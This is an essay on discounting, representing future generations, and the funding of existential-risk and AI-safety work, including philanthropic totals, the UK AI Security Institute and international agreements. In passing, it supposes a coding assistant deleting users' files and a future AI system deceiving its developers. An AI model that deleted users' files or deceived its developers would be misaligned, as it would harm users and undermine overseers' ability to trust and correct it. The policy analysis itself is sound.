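Discounting has a much larger effect than Thorstad's risk of extinction. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in a century counts for less than 1% of its value today. Suppose the population is steady, everyone lives to 80 and ages are evenly spread. Without discounting, people alive today have only a tiny fraction of the years of life still to come in a very long future. They have about 75% of the discounted total at a rate of 5%, and about 31% at 1%. At the higher rate, a world government that served only the living would therefore count most of the benefit, so there would be little reason to expect a whole generation to spend too little.

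Governments that apply a discount rate to lives count later lives for less. Leigh observes that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Economists have good reasons to discount money, but these reasons don't make later lives less important. Money invested now will grow, and later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them.

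Some economists also discount benefits merely because they come later, but *High risk, low reward* notes that many philosophers find this hard to justify. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit is a better reason, though it supports only a low discount rate. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year, and the British government's Stern Review of climate change used 0.1%. Extinction risk would justify a 5% rate only if it were over 99% in every century.

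### Who could speak for future people

Some governments have appointed officials to represent later generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway scheme that the commissioner had opposed, but it also objected to the cost, so the commissioner's influence is unclear. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. *High risk, low reward* credits such reforms with drawing more attention to climate risks, but warns that voters may reject a system that gives the future much more weight than they do. These cases are weak evidence about spending on extinction risk.

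Commissioners who speak for future people also lack an ordinary representative's authority, because the people they represent cannot dismiss them. One commissioner could demand faster growth and another greater caution, both in the name of the same future people. Thompson proposes that the living instead act as trustees of the democratic process, making sure that later citizens can still make their own collective decisions. This requires much less foresight than guessing what those citizens will want, and it plainly includes preventing extinction. But the trustees would still depend on living voters for their budget.

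Shulman and Thornley think those voters should set the limit. They would add to ordinary cost-benefit analysis the public's altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people alive today would pay to benefit others, including future people. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough for extensive refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so a test that counted only lives saved in the near term would justify little spending on them.

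Beyond this limit, Shulman and Thornley argue, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra money to achieve little. Suppose there is a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, and either of two measures would halve it. Whichever measure a government adopts first removes half a percentage point, but the other then removes only a quarter. This second argument is a weak answer to someone who holds the total view, since a quarter of a percentage point is still worth a great deal when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake.

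Willingness to pay can also change. In a survey that the pair cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today. But respondents didn't have to spend any money, so their answers don't show how much anyone would pay to prevent extinction.

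In his online discussion with Thornley, Ord argued that elected leaders may act on their citizens' ideals as well as their interests. People often admire leaders who saw something before the public did, as in the ending of slavery. He agreed that it would be wrong to halve incomes to cut existential risk by one part in a million. But he denied that giving future people equal weight leads to such policies, because a moral theory can limit the sacrifices it demands. In *The Precipice*, he suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protection.

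Thornley replied that he welcomed appeals on behalf of future people, since successful ones would raise the public's willingness to pay. He objected only to governments going far beyond that willingness at great expense. For the United States, 1% of output is roughly $300 billion a year. The package Shulman and Thornley costed, plus the refuges, would come to about $42 billion.

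## From undersupply to the case for funding and governing AI safety

Ord and Thornley were arguing about how much governments should spend. A donor, or a graduate choosing a career, has the narrower question of how much one more dollar or worker would achieve. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, often answer with the public-goods argument. They reason that markets and governments undersupply protection from existential risk, so it is probably neglected, and extra money or work will therefore achieve a lot.

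The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes this inference in full in *The case for reducing existential risks*. It compares problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness, meaning how few resources they already receive. It repeats Bostrom and Ord's argument about nations and generations, and concludes that reducing existential risks should be "among the most neglected ways to do good", which makes it an opportunity for anyone who wants to help.

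### What "neglected" can mean

Calling a problem neglected can mean that the world does less about it than would be best, that the world spends little on it, or that another dollar would achieve a great deal. The public-goods argument gives a reason to believe only the first of these.

The public goods argument explains little about how much is spent on a given problem. 80,000 Hours uses climate change as its example of a problem in which America will underinvest. But a table in the same article, now several years old, shows climate change receiving over $300 billion a year, about 30,000 times the roughly $10 million for AI safety research. Reducing either risk is a global public good, so something other than free riding must explain most of the difference. For instance, a mass movement supported action on climate change but not AI safety.

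For some risks, spending almost nothing may be about right. Ord puts the chance that a stellar explosion destroys humanity's potential this century at one in a billion, and nobody knows how to stop one.

Whether reducing existential risk is a good use of another dollar depends partly on what else that dollar could buy. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Greg Lewis that reducing existential risk saves the lives of people now living at about $300,000 each. American agencies value a life at $7 million or more, so by their standard governments should spend much more on this protection. But the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, was saving a life for about $7,500. A donor who counts only people alive today could therefore save about 40 lives through the charity for what it would cost to save one by reducing existential risk. If Lewis is right, protection from existential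 risk is badly undersupplied, but that donor would still do more good by giving to the charity.

80,000 Hours thinks Lewis is too pessimistic. It thinks $100 billion could plausibly cut the risk by a percentage point. Since it expects 10 billion people to be alive, that would save 100 million lives at $1,000 each. The two estimates differ 300-fold because they rest on different guesses about how large the risk is and how well spending works. The public-goods argument can't settle either question, or how much future people count, which on the total view could matter more than the whole gap.

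Neglectedness is still useful evidence, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. If progress grows with the logarithm of spending, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. After spending grows a hundredfold, each extra dollar produces a hundredth as much progress. 80,000 Hours accepted something like this when it wrote that it might switch to another issue if resources for reducing existential risks rose a hundredfold, which it thought was a long way off.

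### From $10 million to over $1 billion

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on reducing existential risk, or less than $850 million when world output was about $85 trillion. He suggested raising the amount at least a hundredfold, enough to exceed the ice cream market of about $60 billion a year, and perhaps to 1% of output in the long run. He also said, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, that the body that upholds the ban on biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million, less than the cost of running an average McDonald's.

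Ord contrasted the tens of millions of dollars spent on AI safety with the billions spent on making AI systems more capable. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives his range for 2020 as $10 million to $50 million. These figures are now out of date. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field, and it published its recent totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund, a platform for public grant applications, lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving, in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The clearest single government budget is the one that DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, set for the UK AI Security Institute.

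| Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord's estimate of spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving: commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving: the same categories |
| 2025 | about $570 million | Manifund: sum of the grants of all listed funders |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT: budget of the UK AI Security Institute |
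| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving: the same categories as in 2024 |
| 2026 (expected) | about $1.85 billion | Manifund: sum for all listed funders |

The $1.85 billion figure probably overstates philanthropic spending in 2026. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organisations that make their own grants. Many commitments also last several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $250 million of the total is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity, cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November 1.

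A list of grantmakers leaves out most government spending and everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The companies' safety spending would be hard to count even if they published their accounts. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, reduces some risks but also improves the product, so an accountant could record the cost as either safety or product development.

The estimated shortfall depends heavily on what counts as AI safety spending. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. The post compares this with an ideal of $290 billion or more a year for the United States, derived from Jones's model. Against the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, the shortfall is about 150-fold instead of 3,000-fold.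 Spending is still far below the ideal by that standard, but it is now also far above $10 million a year.

Compared with $10 million, the 2026 total is a 185-fold rise. With logarithmic returns and the same opportunities as before, an extra dollar would do about half a percent of what it used to. (The threshold at which 80,000 Hours might switch covered all existential risks together, and total spending on them has almost certainly not grown that much.)

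However, Coefficient Giving now reports finding more grants worth making than before, and argues that current work is more urgent because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But it names staff time as the main limit on its own impact and sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an experienced researcher who joins the field may add more than a large donation would.

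Small projects may still lack money. A grant round run by grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, paid out its entire $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers had endorsed 91. Funding the other endorsed projects at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million, a trivial amount compared with the largest funder's budget. The problem therefore seems to be more the difficulty of finding and checking small projects than the total amount of money available.

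Much more money may also become available for AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* projects $6.84 billion a year for strictly defined safety work, with a jump in available money in 2028. This projection depends on only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, both of which come from selling AI capability. It also depends on how much their owners choose to give to safety.

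### What companies gain from safety

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh argues that companies have strong private reasons to build dangerous capability and weaker ones to build defences. A more powerful model brings its owner profit or strategic advantage, but much of the benefit of better safeguards goes to rivals and future generations, who don't pay for it. His argument gives a reason to expect a shortfall in safeguards even in an industry that spends heavily on research.

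Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can spend $100 million on a new capability that will bring in $150 million. It can also spend $100 million on a safeguard worth $1 billion to the world, but it would capture only 5% of that value. It builds the capability and skips the safeguard, which would return only $50 million.

Leigh wants governments to consider how a new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as growth and jobs. He doesn't conclude that innovation should stop. For AI, he favours closer scrutiny of systems that help design their successors, even if this modestly delays progress. His argument rests on incentives, but he gives no figures for what companies spend on capability or on defence.

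Companies have private reasons to make AI safe. Customers won't keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes their files, people who suffer harm can sue, and a scandal can drive away users and staff. These pressures work best against frequent, limited failures. A company can't pay damages greater than its own worth, and after extinction no court would exist to award them. A safeguard that matters only if some future system tries to deceive its developers also does little to increase this year's sales. Leigh similarly says that markets reward average gains better than they price rare disasters.

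Some safety research isn't a public good, because a developer can keep its findings secret. If a secret method makes its models more reliable than its rivals', the developer has a commercial reason to pay for the research. Everyone still benefits when those models become safer, but other developers can't use the method. Publishing it would help them but remove the competitive advantage that gave the developer a reason to fund the research.

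A few companies pay for shared research anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, though Manifund found no breakdown by contributor. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million, which now appears to be winding down. Both sums are small compared with what philanthropists give.

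### Why Britain pays for the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Britain funds this work, although the argument about nations would seem to predict that it would leave the job to somebody else, since other countries can use what the institute publishes. DSIT planned to give the institute £60 million a year until 2030, enough to maintain its current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, equal to half the four-year plan.

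The institute is worth its cost for the benefit to Britain alone. Its £60 million a year is justified if it saves 30 British lives a year in expectation, at the £2 million per life that Ord attributed to the British government. That means cutting each resident's annual risk of death by about one in 2.3 million. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten this century. If that risk were spread evenly over the century and the catastrophe killed everyone, the institute would need to reduce it by only about one part in 2,300.

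Britain also gets benefits that other countries don't share. HM Treasury justified its wider security package, which includes biosecurity and cyber defence, as a way to protect British infrastructure and give investors the confidence to build in Britain. It wanted the institute to keep the country at the forefront of understanding AI, though it also mentioned a shared scientific understanding. Taylor (2026) notes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. Political pressure also played a part. Security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models had increased the demand for governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

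So a government acting largely for national reasons can supply something useful to the whole world, though this doesn't show that it supplies enough. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute itself judges that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This might mean that there is a lot left for extra money to do, or that the problem is hard and money buys slow progress.

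On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Some governments may now free-ride instead of building their own institutes. This may matter little for published tests, since one good evaluation can serve everybody, although a second tester might catch the first one's mistakes.

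### Research one country can fund, and restraint it cannot

Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West, applied the phrase to AI safety itself in a 2024 statement from Venice. They asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and to require developers to show with high confidence that models above certain levels of capability are safe before deploying them. They also asked for independent research on safety and on ways to verify that parties are keeping an agreement. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper, looks for lessons in climate policy, nuclear safety and global health.

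One funder can supply some of this alone. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page lists $450,000 for the dialogues over two years. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $63,000 grant for a public dashboard where officials and researchers can compare the results of AI evaluations. One funder can also supply alignment research if the results are published. The argument for funding work because it is neglected is strongest in these cases, provided funders can find capable people to do it.

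Developers still have to use the research, which may raise their costs. If a published safeguard makes a model 10% more expensive to run, a company in close competition has a reason to leave it out. A country can fund the research on its own, but it can't make foreign companies adopt the results.

Restraint is harder still, because one capable developer can defeat a rule against deploying dangerous models, a weakness that arms treaties share. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Two of them, prompt incident reporting and independent expert checks, would do some good even if only some developers took part. The other two are meant to keep AI under human control and out of the hands of bad actors. A single determined developer could defeat either of these, as well as Leigh's own proposal to slow self-improving AI.

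More money can't replace a party's consent to an agreement, but it can make agreements easier to reach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI developers. The inspections would look for security failures, such as leaks from the laboratory, before a model's release. Research on verification could also help, since a government has less reason to fear cheating that it can detect. One country could pay for that research, even though the agreement it supports would need all the countries with leading developers to take part.
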